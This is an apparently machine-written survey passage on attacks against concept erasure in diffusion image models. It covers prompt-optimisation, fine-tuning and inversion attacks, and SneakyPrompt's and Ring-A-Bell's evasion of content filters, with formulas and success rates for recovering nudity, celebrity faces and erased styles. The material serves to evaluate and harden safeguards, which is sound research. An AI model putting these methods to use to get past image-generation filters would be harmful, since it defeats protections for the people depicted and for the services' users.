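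UnlearnDiffAtk's speed advantage is more consistent. It took 26.29 minutes per I2P prompt on a single graphics card, compared with 34.70 for P4D. For objects, the times were 31.32 and 43.65 minutes. The results suggest that UnlearnDiffAtk is a faster attack of about the same strength, and they show that the unerased model's predictions are not essential.

### Why the same loss did badly in an earlier test

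That conclusion seems to conflict with one of P4D's experiments. The PEZ prompt inversion baseline, which used the true noise as the target, has essentially the same loss as UnlearnDiffAtk. But it succeeded only about half as often as P4D-N against ESD's nudity erasure.

| | PEZ prompt inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Replaces the original | Keeps the original and adds five tokens |
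| Noise levels | One arbitrary step per update | 50 sampled steps |
| Choice of tokens | Nearest to a moving vector | From weights over the vocabulary |
| Test prompts | 361, none successful without an attack | 142, a fifth successful without an attack |
| Success on ESD, nudity | 26.59% | 76.05% |

Differences between the test prompts account for little of the gap. Even assuming that every prompt that worked without an attack also worked with one, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on about 70% of the others.

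The evidence for prompt format is much stronger. The random-text controls described earlier suggested that an attack that keeps the original wording only has to disturb the erasure, while PEZ prompt inversion also has to build the description. On these nudity prompts, random tokens alone succeeded only 0.95% of the time. P4D also did better against ESD in Zhang and colleagues' test (69.71%) than in its own, so the easier conditions helped both losses.

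In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each attack 64 tokens to optimise and kept none of the original wording fixed. UnlearnDiffAtk produced churches in 4.8% of images from an ESD model, compared with 24.6% for P4D and 20.2% for a plain request. P4D did better in 24 of the 30 combinations of erasure method and content. Both groups found the single-model approach weaker when the attack optimised the whole prompt.

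How the noise levels affect the attack is conjecture. The true noise reflects every detail of the target picture, including details that no short prompt can specify, such as the exact position of every branch. P4D's target is a prediction that another network made from text, so it should be easier to match with text. Averaging over many noise levels may reduce this disadvantage of using the true noise, but no experiment has isolated the effect. Zhang and colleagues also don't make clear whether each update averages over the 50 steps or uses them in turn.

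Beerens and colleagues compared the two losses using free embeddings and 100 target pictures, and found little difference on most models. On ESD's nudity erasure, for example, the rates were 98.4% and 98.2%. The losses can therefore be almost equally effective when the search is easy and uses many pictures. It is unknown whether the extra pictures or the freedom from real tokens explains the similar results, and the effect of the token-selection method is also untested. An experiment could separate these effects by running both losses on the same prompts and changing one feature at a time.

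### RECORD: replacing one token at a time

Beerens and colleagues also introduced an attack, RECORD, which changes the search method. It uses P4D's loss, so it also needs the unprotected model.

RECORD starts from random tokens and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries a sample of random tokens and averages their gradients to estimate a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then computes the true loss for a shortlist and accepts the best candidate only if it also lowers the loss on a fixed set of noisy images. Unlike PEZ, RECORD cannot drift away from a good prompt, because the loss on that fixed set never rises.

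The averaging addresses the error in the token-swap estimates described earlier. In the four-token toy vocabulary, the gradient at A predicted a change of −3.4 for a swap to D, but the true change was −1.40. The average of the gradients at all four tokens is (−0.8, −0.6), which predicts −1.40 for D, −0.80 for B and −0.60 for C. These predictions are exact only because the four tokens lie at equal distances from their centre. In a real vocabulary, the average still gives an approximation, but it depends less on the token currently in that position.

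Beerens and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though not every method on every kind of content. For each test they made 50 prompts, generated ten images from each and reported the share of all 500 images that showed the erased content. They identified that content with a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Erased content and method | Plain request | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
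|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style, ESD | 3.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| Churches, ESD | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.8% | 75.2% |
| Parachutes, ESD | 0.8% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 44.6% |
| Nudity, ESD | 49.2% | 37.6% | 19.2% | 70.6% |
| Churches, AdvUnlearn | 1.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 57.0% |
| Churches, ScissorHands | 1.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 8.6% |

RECORD outperformed the other two attacks in 27 of the 30 combinations. AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder and includes attacks in its training, resisted the two older attacks much better than it resisted RECORD. ScissorHands resisted the attacks best, but partly because it damages the model's images in general.

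The paper's claim of a tenfold improvement holds for Van Gogh's style on ESD but exaggerates the general advantage. UnlearnDiffAtk normally keeps the original prompt, and it had reached 32% on the same style and 60% on churches that way. The two studies used different prompts, classifiers and ways of counting, so the percentages are not directly comparable. RECORD's clearest advantage is in writing a long prompt from scratch.

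The number of tokens also mattered more here than in the earlier studies. RECORD recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 26.2% of images with 16 tokens, 40.0% with 32 and 64.0% with 64. For churches, the rates were 58.0%, 67.0% and 75.2%. A more effective search can apparently make better use of extra tokens, although the rate for garbage trucks on AdvUnlearn fell from 63.8% to 50.0% with more tokens.

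### Why erased models remain vulnerable

Beerens and colleagues also found that the text encodings of RECORD's successful prompts stayed far from that of an ordinary request for a Van Gogh painting, even after optimisation. An erasure method that blocks only encodings near the concept's name would therefore miss these prompts.

The researchers then recorded activity in the narrowest layers of the U-Net, where earlier work had found patterns related to a picture's meaning. They compared it with a reference, the original model's activity when it generated an image in Van Gogh's style. When an erased model produced an image in that style from a RECORD prompt, its activity was about as far from the reference as the original model's activity for a photograph of a sports car. With the ordinary Van Gogh prompt, the erased model's activity stayed much closer to the reference, yet the image was not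 in Van Gogh's style.

They conclude that erasure changes how the U-Net responds to text and leaves the information in place. The successful images support this better than the activity measurements do. With the weights fixed, a prompt of a few dozen tokens can hardly supply the details of a painting style, so most of those details must come from the model. The distances are harder to interpret. The erased model may stay close to the reference only because it has the same prompt and nearly the same weights. And if two Van Gogh paintings can be as far apart as a painting and a sports car, distance in these layers is a poor measure of whether the style is present.

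Such measurements are unnecessary for AdvUnlearn. It changes only the text encoder, so the U-Net can still generate anything it could before.

### Attacks on transformer-based models

Flux.1 [dev], an open model from Black Forest Labs, differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in most of the parts that these attacks use. It predicts velocities with a transformer and gets most of its text information from the T5 encoder, while CLIP contributes only a coarse summary of the prompt. It has no separate cross-attention layers, because its attention layers process text and image vectors together.

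Jiang and colleagues argue that these changes often cause attacks designed for Stable Diffusion to fail. T5 represents the meaning of a whole sentence, so single words have less predictable effects. Its large encodings also make each step of a prompt search take a lot of computation. Optimising the CLIP input instead had almost no effect on the picture.

Their own attack, ReFlux, adds a small set of trainable weights to the erased model using LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, rather than searching for a prompt. Jiang and colleagues had observed that erasure methods on Flux all reduce attention from the image to the concept's tokens, so ReFlux trains the model to restore it.

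Simply maximising this attention ruins the images. If s is the total share of attention on the concept's tokens and p is the share on one of them, the gradient with respect to that token's raw score is p(1 − s). It shrinks towards zero as s approaches 1, but s never reaches 1 at any finite score, so the optimiser keeps pushing the scores up. ReFlux therefore penalises large attention values and rewards a more even spread. It also trains the model towards a new velocity prediction:

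v(x_t, t) + η [v(x_t, c, t) − v(x_t, t)]

Here v is the predicted velocity, x_t is the noisy latent and c is the erased concept. This is ESD's training target with the minus sign changed to a plus, so it strengthens the concept, whereas ESD suppresses it. A third term keeps the rest of the picture stable. In a test on 50 well-known people, the velocity term alone restored the right identity 67.1% of the time, and the full method did so 92.4% of the time.

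ReFlux changes only 3.57 megabytes of weights. The attacker trains once per concept and can then use ordinary prompts, each of which takes about half a minute. On 109 nudity prompts, ReFlux succeeded 72% to 99% of the time, depending on the erased model, compared with 10% to 44% without an attack.

In the same experiment, however, a version of UnlearnDiffAtk that Jiang and colleagues adapted to Flux succeeded on 64% to 98% of the prompts, which suggests that Flux doesn't defeat prompt attacks. Jiang and colleagues say that UnlearnDiffAtk often produces distorted images on Flux, which NudeNet still flags as nudity. When Ablating Concepts was used to erase everyday things such as cars and shoes, UnlearnDiffAtk scored 98.6%, almost the same as ReFlux's 99.1%. Every method had difficulty recovering Van Gogh's style. On an ESD model, the classifier placed it among its top three guesses for 24%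 of images from UnlearnDiffAtk and 22% from ReFlux.

In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks on Flux. They counted only five of NudeNet's nine labels for exposed body parts, those that indicate explicit nudity, and left out labels such as feet, bellies and armpits. On unmodified Flux, this reduced the detection rate from 51.58% to 19.65%. The table gives the range across erasure methods.

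| Attack on erased Flux models, nudity | Jiang and colleagues | Tae and colleagues, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10–44% | 2–19% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, adapted | 64–98% | 0–24% |
| ReFlux | 72–99% | 1–23% |
| Concept Score Relearning | – | 33–58% |

The stricter labels probably explain part of the drop, but can't easily explain all of it. Under the strict count, ReFlux scored 3.51% against ESD, the same as the rate without an attack, although Jiang and colleagues had measured 86% and 90% on their two ESD models. The groups trained their own erased models and made their own adaptations of UnlearnDiffAtk. Tae and colleagues' version also did badly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the attack originated, reaching 3.51% against ESD's nudity erasure compared with Zhang and colleagues' 76.05%. Tae and colleagues' low figures for older attacks are therefore weak evidence that Flux is resistant.

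Tae and colleagues propose Concept Score Relearning, an attack that retrains part or all of the erased model on the same kind of target as ReFlux. The target uses predictions from the original, unerased model, so the attacker needs that model as well as the ability to change the erased model's weights. The same formula works for models that predict noise and models that predict velocity. One round of training takes about 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five minutes on Flux.

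These fine-tuning attacks test something different from UnlearnDiffAtk, because training can teach a model a concept it has lost. When Tae and colleagues replaced the pictures of the concept with unrelated ones, the success rate on Flux fell from 38.25% to 2.81%. Much of the recovery therefore depended on the training pictures. One retrained model also produced explicit nudity in 58.25% of images, about three times the rate of Flux before any erasure, so fine-tuning had done much more than undo the edit. A prompt attack doesn't change the weights, so its successes are better evidence of what an erased model can still generate.

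Prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 remain a standard test. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested nine erasure methods against five attacks, including UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D. But according to *VisualErase* (2026), newer attacks optimise embeddings directly instead of searching for words, and some use no text at all.

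## Learned embeddings and recovered starting noise: what an erased model still knows

If a search for prompts fails to make a model generate churches after they have been erased, the erasure may have worked, or the search may have been too weak. Pham and colleagues therefore use a soft prompt, a new word vector learned from pictures. Later groups leave the prompt empty and look for a starting noise that the erased model turns into a church. Outsiders can rarely feed such inputs to a hosted service, so these methods are mostly useful for testing whether the concept is still in the weights.

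### Learning a new word from pictures

The attack, Concept Inversion, builds on textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues developed so that users could give a model a word for something of their own. The attacker collects pictures of churches, adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary and gives it a vector v. The weights stay fixed. Only v changes, to reduce the ordinary denoising loss on the pictures:

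minimise over v: E ‖ε − ε_θ′(z_t, c(v), t)‖²

Here c(v) is the text encoder's output for a phrase that contains the placeholder. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the same loss but optimizes real tokens against one target picture. Concept Inversion averages the loss over about 30 pictures of an object, so the vector mainly captures what the pictures have in common. The attacker can then put the placeholder into new prompts and generate new pictures of churches from any random seed.

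Pham and colleagues tested seven safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five change the model's weights, including Selective Amnesia, which trains the model to draw a substitute when prompted with the concept's name. The table gives the share of images in which ResNet-50 recognised the object, first when the prompt used the object's ordinary name and then when it used the learned vector.

| Safeguard | Church: name | Church: vector | French horn: name | French horn: vector | Ten objects: name | Ten objects: vector |
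|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.8% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 10.0% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.4% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 56.2% | 65.6% | 0.2% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 25.4% | 78.4% | 62.4% | 99.0% | 28.6% | 76.2% |
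| SLD (medium) | 20.6% | 72.0% | 17.0% | 97.6% | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| None | 79.6% | – | 99.3% | – | 77.9% | – |

With the learned vector, the ESD model produced churches more reliably than the unedited model does with the word "church". Learned vectors also recovered artistic styles. Fifty people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture had a given artist's style, and the average across the seven safeguards rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

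Forget-Me-Not was the main exception, as the vector recovered no churches or springer spaniels from it and almost no chain saws. Pham and colleagues had to choose the training length for these models themselves, and they note that models that resist the attack can also produce poor images for prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

Plain textual inversion failed against the two guidance safeguards. This is to be expected, because a vector that simply means "church" triggers the same correction as the word. Pham and colleagues changed the objective so that the prediction after the safeguard's correction matches the ordinary guided prediction for "church". For a negative prompt, with c as the encoding of "church", setting the two equal gives

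ε_θ(z_t, c(v), t) − ε_θ(z_t, t) = (2 − 1/α) [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the vector has to steer the image towards a church about 1.87 times as strongly as the word does. SLD's strongest setting was the hardest to overcome, though it can change a picture beyond recognition. These two results are weak evidence of what the weights contain, because neither safeguard edits the weights.

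### Does the vector bring the concept with it?

One objection to the results on erased models is that the church may come from the attacker's pictures rather than from the model. Textual inversion is designed to teach a model new things, and the attacker fits the vector to pictures of churches.

A word vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, far too few to store 30 photographs. But they might be enough to make the model combine towers, pointed windows and stone walls, all of which it can still draw, into a church. If so, recovering an erased church this way would show only that the model can draw buildings.

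Pham and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they learned vectors for four film characters and used LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images, to check whether Stable Diffusion had been trained on them. Sonic and Miles Morales appear in it many times, Gwen Stacy hardly appears, and Spider-Man 2099 doesn't appear at all. The vectors for the last two worked much worse. In the second control, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one without zeros. A vector fitted to zeros worked worse in the model trained without them.

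Both controls are evidence against the idea that the vector supplies everything. The digit test is the clearer of the two, because some film characters may be harder to draw than others. But Pham and colleagues show the results only as example images, without success rates, and "worse" results could still include partial successes. Churches also share many features with other buildings, so assembling one from parts may be easier than the controls suggest. Measuring how much of ESD's 60.1% comes from knowledge the edit left behind would have required a copy of Stable Diffusion trained without churches.

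They also found that vectors learned on erased models work in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they conclude that erasure merely moves a concept to new embeddings. A simpler reading is that the original model already responded to these vectors and the edit left that response intact.

### Why another test found textual inversion weak

In Chin and colleagues' comparison with P4D, textual inversion succeeded on only 11.91% of nudity prompts against ESD. The main difference is that Chin and colleagues learned the vector without the protected model, whereas Pham and colleagues learn it on the erased model. Fitting a vector to the original model does not push it away from the region that ESD changed, and it may well end up close to the concept's name. P4D's prompts showed the same pattern in the transfer tests between ESD and SLD.

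Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, ran both attacks on the same ESD models, learning the vector on the erased model.

| Erased with ESD | P4D | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Tench | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 30.0% | 8.0% |

The nudity test was easier because it kept the original prompts and put the learned word in front of them. The vector learned for Van Gogh tended to produce portraits of the painter instead of other subjects in his style. The attack is evidently sensitive to other features the example pictures share, and there were only six pictures here.

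### Running the generator backwards

An attacker can avoid the text altogether by choosing the starting noise. Some samplers, such as DDIM, add no randomness after the start, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture. Inversion runs the sampler's steps in reverse, from a picture of a church, for example, to a noise pattern that should lead to it.

Each backward step has to satisfy

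z_t = k₁ z_{t−1} + k₂ ε_θ′(z_t, c, t)

where the noise schedule fixes k₁ and k₂. The difficulty is that z_t appears on both sides, since the network needs it to make the prediction from which z_t follows. Standard inversion gets around this by using the prediction for z_{t−1} instead.

An invented example shows the resulting error. Suppose the latent is a single number with z_{t−1} = 1, k₁ = 0.9 and k₂ = 0.3, and the network always predicts half its input. The shortcut gives 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.05, while the exact answer is 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.059. Running the sampler forwards from 1.05 leads back to 0.992 instead of 1, a small error that can build up over 50 steps.

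In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used a more accurate inversion method on nine kinds of erased model, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They reason that if a model has forgotten churches, no likely starting noise should lead to a good picture of one. Their inversion still uses each picture's caption as a guide.

The church results were nearly the same with or without erasure. A classifier recognised a church in 96% of the regenerated pictures, both for the seven erasure methods tested on churches and for the unedited model. The pixel-level match to the originals was 28.7 to 28.8 decibels, and Rusanovsky and colleagues count 25 as high quality.

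They then checked whether the recovered noise was likely under the Gaussian distribution from which starting noise normally comes. Their score compares the noise for pictures of the erased concept with the noise for ordinary photographs, based on how far each lies from typical Gaussian noise. For churches, the score was 2.06 before erasure and between 1.78 and 2.17 afterwards, so erasure had barely made the noise for church pictures less likely.

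This likelihood test is weaker than it sounds. For standard Gaussian noise,

−log P(z) = constant + ½ Σ z_i²

so the score depends only on the sum of the squared entries, which is the overall strength of the noise. It ignores how the entries are arranged. A pattern containing the faint outline of a church can have the same score as pure static. The noise also has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, exactly as many as the latent of the finished picture, which leaves far more room for smuggling a church in than the 768 numbers of a word vector.

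Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether inversion can reproduce any image equally well. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The match fell to 15 decibels, compared with about 26 for the intact picture, and the recovered noise was less likely. Inversion therefore doesn't reproduce all images equally well. But a shuffled picture doesn't look like a photograph, so the test doesn't show what would happen with an ordinary photograph of something the model had never seen.

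Many different starting noise patterns can also lead to the same church image. Rusanovsky and colleagues began with ten unrelated photographs, adjusted each one's latent until it decoded to the church, and inverted the results to recover the starting noise. The ten noise patterns were far apart, yet a classifier recognised a church in 86% to 94% of the pictures generated from them. Blocking particular noise patterns would therefore be a poor defence.

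Inversion is of little use as an attack because it returns a near copy of a picture the attacker already had. Rusanovsky and colleagues present it as an analysis rather than an attack. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) likewise uses DDIM inversion to measure the traces of a concept that remain after unlearning, and reports that erased concepts can often be restored with little effort.

### Inversion with an empty prompt

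Captions are a problem for this kind of test because an erased model is trained to resist them. When Xiang and colleagues inverted pictures of tench on an ESD model with a text prompt, only 30% of the regenerated pictures showed the fish. Their method, TINA, uses an empty prompt for both inversion and regeneration. Classifier-free guidance then has no effect, because its two predictions are identical. Neither ESD nor UCE tries to change the empty-prompt prediction, so TINA tests a way of generating the concept that these edits were not designed to block.

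Without a caption, the errors of standard inversion do more harm. TINA corrects them by adjusting z_t at every step until the two sides of the backward equation agree:

minimise over z_t: ‖k₁ z_{t−1} + k₂ ε_θ′(z_t, t) − z_t‖²

In the one-number example, this correction moves 1.05 towards 1.059. On the ESD model, TINA recovered tench from 70% of the pictures, compared with 46% when Xiang and colleagues cut the optimisation short.

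Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods, though not every method on every concept. TINA succeeded 68% to 78% of the time on five models with tench erased, and 70% to 80% of the time on seven of eight models with Van Gogh's style erased. On the eighth, which used STEREO, a defence trained to resist attacks, it succeeded 44% of the time, and the regenerated pictures often kept the painting's layout but lost the brushwork. The researchers took TINA's success as proof that erasure only obscures concepts.

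### The untrained network

A few months later, the same group found a serious flaw in that argument. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran TINA on an untrained noise predictor with random weights. TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style 60% of the time and Taylor Swift's face 88% of the time. Its 70% for Van Gogh's style on ESD was thus only ten points higher than its result on the untrained network, and its 44% on STEREO was lower.

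This is probably because random weights give predictions with little useful content. Each backward step then does little more than multiply the latent by k₁, which is below 1. After 50 steps the "noise" is a very faint copy of the picture, and running the sampler forwards amplifies that copy back into the picture without any contribution from the network.

TINA+ detects this by tracking the latent's energy, the sum of its squared entries. If z is the latent of the original picture and D = 16,384 is the number of entries, adding real noise would give an expected energy of

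a ‖z‖² + (1 − a) D

where a again falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At the noisy end this is close to 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 181, while a faint copy of a picture has an energy near zero. TINA+ adds a penalty to the search whenever the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low, which at the noisy end means below about 14,600. It also skips the earliest backward steps, where the energy measure is unreliable, by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. Skipping those steps only reduced the false recoveries to 28% for Van Gogh and 60% for Taylor Swift. With the penalty as well, both fell to zero.

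The attack still worked on erased models. The last column gives UnlearnDiffAtk's results for comparison.

| Target | Random weights, TINA | Random weights, TINA+ | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, TINA+ | STEREO, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 60% | 0% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
| Taylor Swift | 88% | 0% | 96% | 94% | 0% |
| Churches | – | – | 90% | 78% | 10% |
| Tench | – | – | 64% | 66% | 2% |

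Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to remove parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based image model. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures.

The untrained network is a much weaker control than the one Pham and colleagues used for digits, because it has learned nothing about edges, faces or buildings. The zeros in the table show that TINA+ needs a trained network, but not that the network must have been trained on churches. A good image model might reconstruct an ordinary photograph of almost anything, given noise chosen for that photograph. The energy penalty can't exclude this because, like Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood score, it depends only on the strength of the noise, not its arrangement.

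Xiang and colleagues offer some further evidence from inside the models. They recovered noise for four erased objects. The four groups of noise overlapped when plotted, while the activity they caused in the middle of the U-Net formed separate groups. They interpret this as a sign that concept-related representations have survived. But any network should show different activity when it generates a church than when it generates a fish. The four groups also came from four separately edited models, which could account for part of the separation.

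### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method might work, avoidance and destruction. If the erased concept is "church", avoidance means that the word no longer guides the model towards a church, although the model can still readily produce one. Destruction means that the model is unlikely to produce a church whatever the input, and the word leads to the nearest thing the model can still draw.

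An ordinary test can't separate these, because both kinds of model return a sensible picture without a church. Lu and colleagues therefore gave the models several kinds of help. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artistic styles. The seven include two variants of ESD and three methods that have not come up so far:

- Gradient ascent reverses normal training and makes the model worse at removing noise from pictures of the concept.
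- Task Vector first trains a copy to be better at the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model.
- RECE repeats a UCE-like calculation, each time looking for embeddings that still bring the concept back and removing them.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The last row gives the accuracy on concepts that were supposed to survive.

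| Probe | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Textual inversion | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 36.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
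| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 6.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Added noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.7% | 60.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

Textual inversion, learned on each erased model, was the strongest probe for UCE, RECE and ESD-x. It recovered objects erased with ESD-u about half as often as it did in Pham and colleagues' test, which also used ESD-u for objects. Each group trained its own models, and their lists of objects differ slightly.

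In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the picture. STEREO blocked nearly all the learned vectors, but completed the erased object 21.2% of the time when it took over after ten steps. RECE, which had resisted UnlearnDiffAtk fairly well, completed it 45.4% of the time. These figures don't measure the erased model's knowledge alone, because some of the object is already present in the half-formed picture. But a ten-step start does not guarantee that the object will appear, since gradient ascent completed it 3.2% of the time.

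The added-noise probe requires no optimisation or example pictures. It adds more random noise than usual after each denoising step, so the process can depart from the path the edited model would otherwise follow. Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt at various noise levels and kept the one that best matched the concept's name according to CLIP, which gives the probe an advantage over a single attempt. Much of the effect comes from ordinary randomness. Samplers with a normal amount of added noise recovered 20.6% of objects from ESD-x, 18.3% from UCE and 13.8% from ESD-u. The extra noise raised these rates to 30.7%, 21.9% and 27.7% respectively. In individual cases, the probe produced a church where both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

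Lu and colleagues also masked the centre of a picture and had the erased model fill it in. Classifier accuracy is almost useless here because the classifier saw the whole picture and the mask covered about a fifth of it, so accuracy ranged only from 61.7% to 69.1%. CLIP scores for the masked area alone are more informative. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. Task Vector, which had resisted textual inversion, still filled in a recognisable piece of *The Starry Night*.

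Finally, they tracked how each model's images changed as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one replacement. With ESD, they became varied, like images generated from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues take this as a further sign that ESD interferes with guidance and leaves the concept in place. They classify ESD and UCE as avoidance, and gradient ascent as closest to destruction. They place STEREO and Task Vector somewhere in between, depending on the probe.

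### Suppressed or removed

The case for suppression is strongest for UCE. Its models generate unrelated things well, and a single learned vector brings back most of the erased objects. Results from Lu and colleagues also weaken the objection that the vector itself supplies the concept. When they fitted vectors to pictures of the erased objects on the gradient-ascent models, the vectors recovered the objects only 0.6% of the time. If the pictures alone were enough, those vectors should have worked too.

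That comparison isn't perfect, because gradient ascent damages the model in general. STEREO also does general damage, but too little to explain its resistance, which evidently comes from something it does specifically to the erased concepts. Accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 30% lower for STEREO than for UCE. If textual inversion's success rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 50% on STEREO, not 6.3%.

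It is unclear how much visual knowledge STEREO removes. On STEREO models, learned vectors recovered 6.3% of objects and starting from half-formed pictures recovered 21.2%, while TINA+ recovered churches from 78% of its target pictures. These rates come from different tests, but they are higher when the tester supplies more of the picture. Xiang and colleagues conclude that STEREO cut the link from text and left the visual knowledge intact. The results would also fit a model that has lost much of its knowledge of churches and reconstructs them from detailed input.

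Running the same probes on a large model never trained on churches would distinguish the two explanations. If TINA+ also recovered churches from 78% of pictures there, its result on STEREO would not be evidence of residual knowledge. If it recovered hardly any, Xiang and colleagues would be right. Only the small digit experiment has used such a control, and only for textual inversion.

Rusanovsky and colleagues suspect that complete erasure may be intractable because so many noise patterns lead to each picture. There may also be no sharp line between a concept and its neighbours. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, and point out that current methods can't control whether it does. In their tests, the models that best resisted the probes were the worst at drawing everything else.

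## How white-box attacks differ from black-box search

A search without gradients tries a prompt on the model, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next prompt. In the four-token toy vocabulary, this means testing A, B, C and D in turn and keeping D. A single gradient computed at A estimates the effect of swapping A for each of the other three tokens. This advantage is far larger with CLIP's full vocabulary, since each query in a search without gradients still tests only one prompt.

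The feedback can also be very coarse. If a service rejects a request for a church, the attacker learns that this wording failed, but not how close it came to passing. A black-box attack therefore depends heavily on how it chooses the next prompt to try.

### SneakyPrompt: learning from a filter's answers

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for prompts that get past the filters around an image model. (This is not the Yang group that wrote MMA-Diffusion.) The attacker pays for each query to a hosted service and receives either a picture or a sign that the filter blocked the request.

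Suppose the filter blocks "church". The attack keeps the rest of the prompt and looks for other tokens to replace that word. A small network, the policy, gives each replacement a probability. The attack draws a replacement, sends the new prompt and draws again if the filter blocks it. If an image comes back, CLIP measures how well it matches the original prompt, and the search continues until the match is good enough.

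This is reinforcement learning. The policy receives one reward for passing the filter and another for keeping the meaning, and each reward makes similar choices more likely. Both rewards are necessary because a string of random words would usually pass the filter but would not produce an image of a church.

For a harmless demonstration, Yang, Hui and colleagues added a filter against cats and dogs to OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and found prompts that still produced both animals. The replacements shown in an early version of their paper are invented strings of letters, while those in the published version are ordinary words that make no sense in their sentences. Both kinds look odd, and *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) notes that such substitutions make prompts easier to detect.

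The attack also bypassed DALL·E 2's own filter. In the same evaluation, the manual technique of Rando and colleagues and several older text attacks failed to bypass it. However, a successful prompt doesn't always work again, because a new random seed produces a different image.

SneakyPrompt is much less useful against safeguards that change what the model draws. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* tested it on nudity prompts with a limit of 60 queries. Against ESD, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 12.63% of the prompts, the same rate as with no attack. Against three settings of SLD, its success rates were within about five percentage points of the no-attack rates, and two were lower.

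The explanation given there is that an erased model usually returns a harmless picture, which the filter accepts, so the search stops too early. The reward for meaning should discourage this, because a picture without the content matches the prompt less well, but it was evidently not strong enough.

### Ring-A-Bell: adding a concept to a prompt's encoding

Ring-A-Bell, published at ICLR 2024, does almost all its work before contacting the target. It starts with pairs of sentences that differ only in one concept, such as "a village with a church" and "a village". A public text encoder τ encodes both, and the attack averages the differences:

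d = (1/N) Σ_i [τ(P_i with the concept) − τ(P_i without it)]

Averaging the differences removes most of what is particular to any one sentence. For example, if each encoding had two numbers, one pair of sentences might give (5, 3) − (2, 1) = (3, 2) and another (4, 5) − (3, 1) = (1, 4). The concept direction d would be the average of these differences, (2, 3).

The attack then adds this direction to the encoding of a chosen prompt P and looks for a hard prompt P̂ whose encoding is close to the sum:

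minimise over P̂: ‖τ(P̂) − [τ(P) + λ d]‖²

The factor λ sets the strength of the concept. With P at (1, 1) and λ = 2, Ring-A-Bell searches for tokens that encode near (5, 7). Unlike MMA-Diffusion, which copies the encoding of an existing request, Ring-A-Bell can target a point that no ordinary sentence about churches would encode to, and which the erasure may not have covered.

Ring-A-Bell uses a genetic algorithm to find the tokens. It begins with 200 random prompts, combines parts of the better ones, changes some tokens at random and repeats this for 3,000 generations. This requires up to about 600,000 encodings per prompt, but encoding a few tokens takes far less computation than generating a picture, and the search doesn't query the target.

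The main test used 95 nudity prompts from I2P against safeguards for Stable Diffusion, with one image per prompt. In the last column, a prompt is a success if any of three versions of the attack worked.

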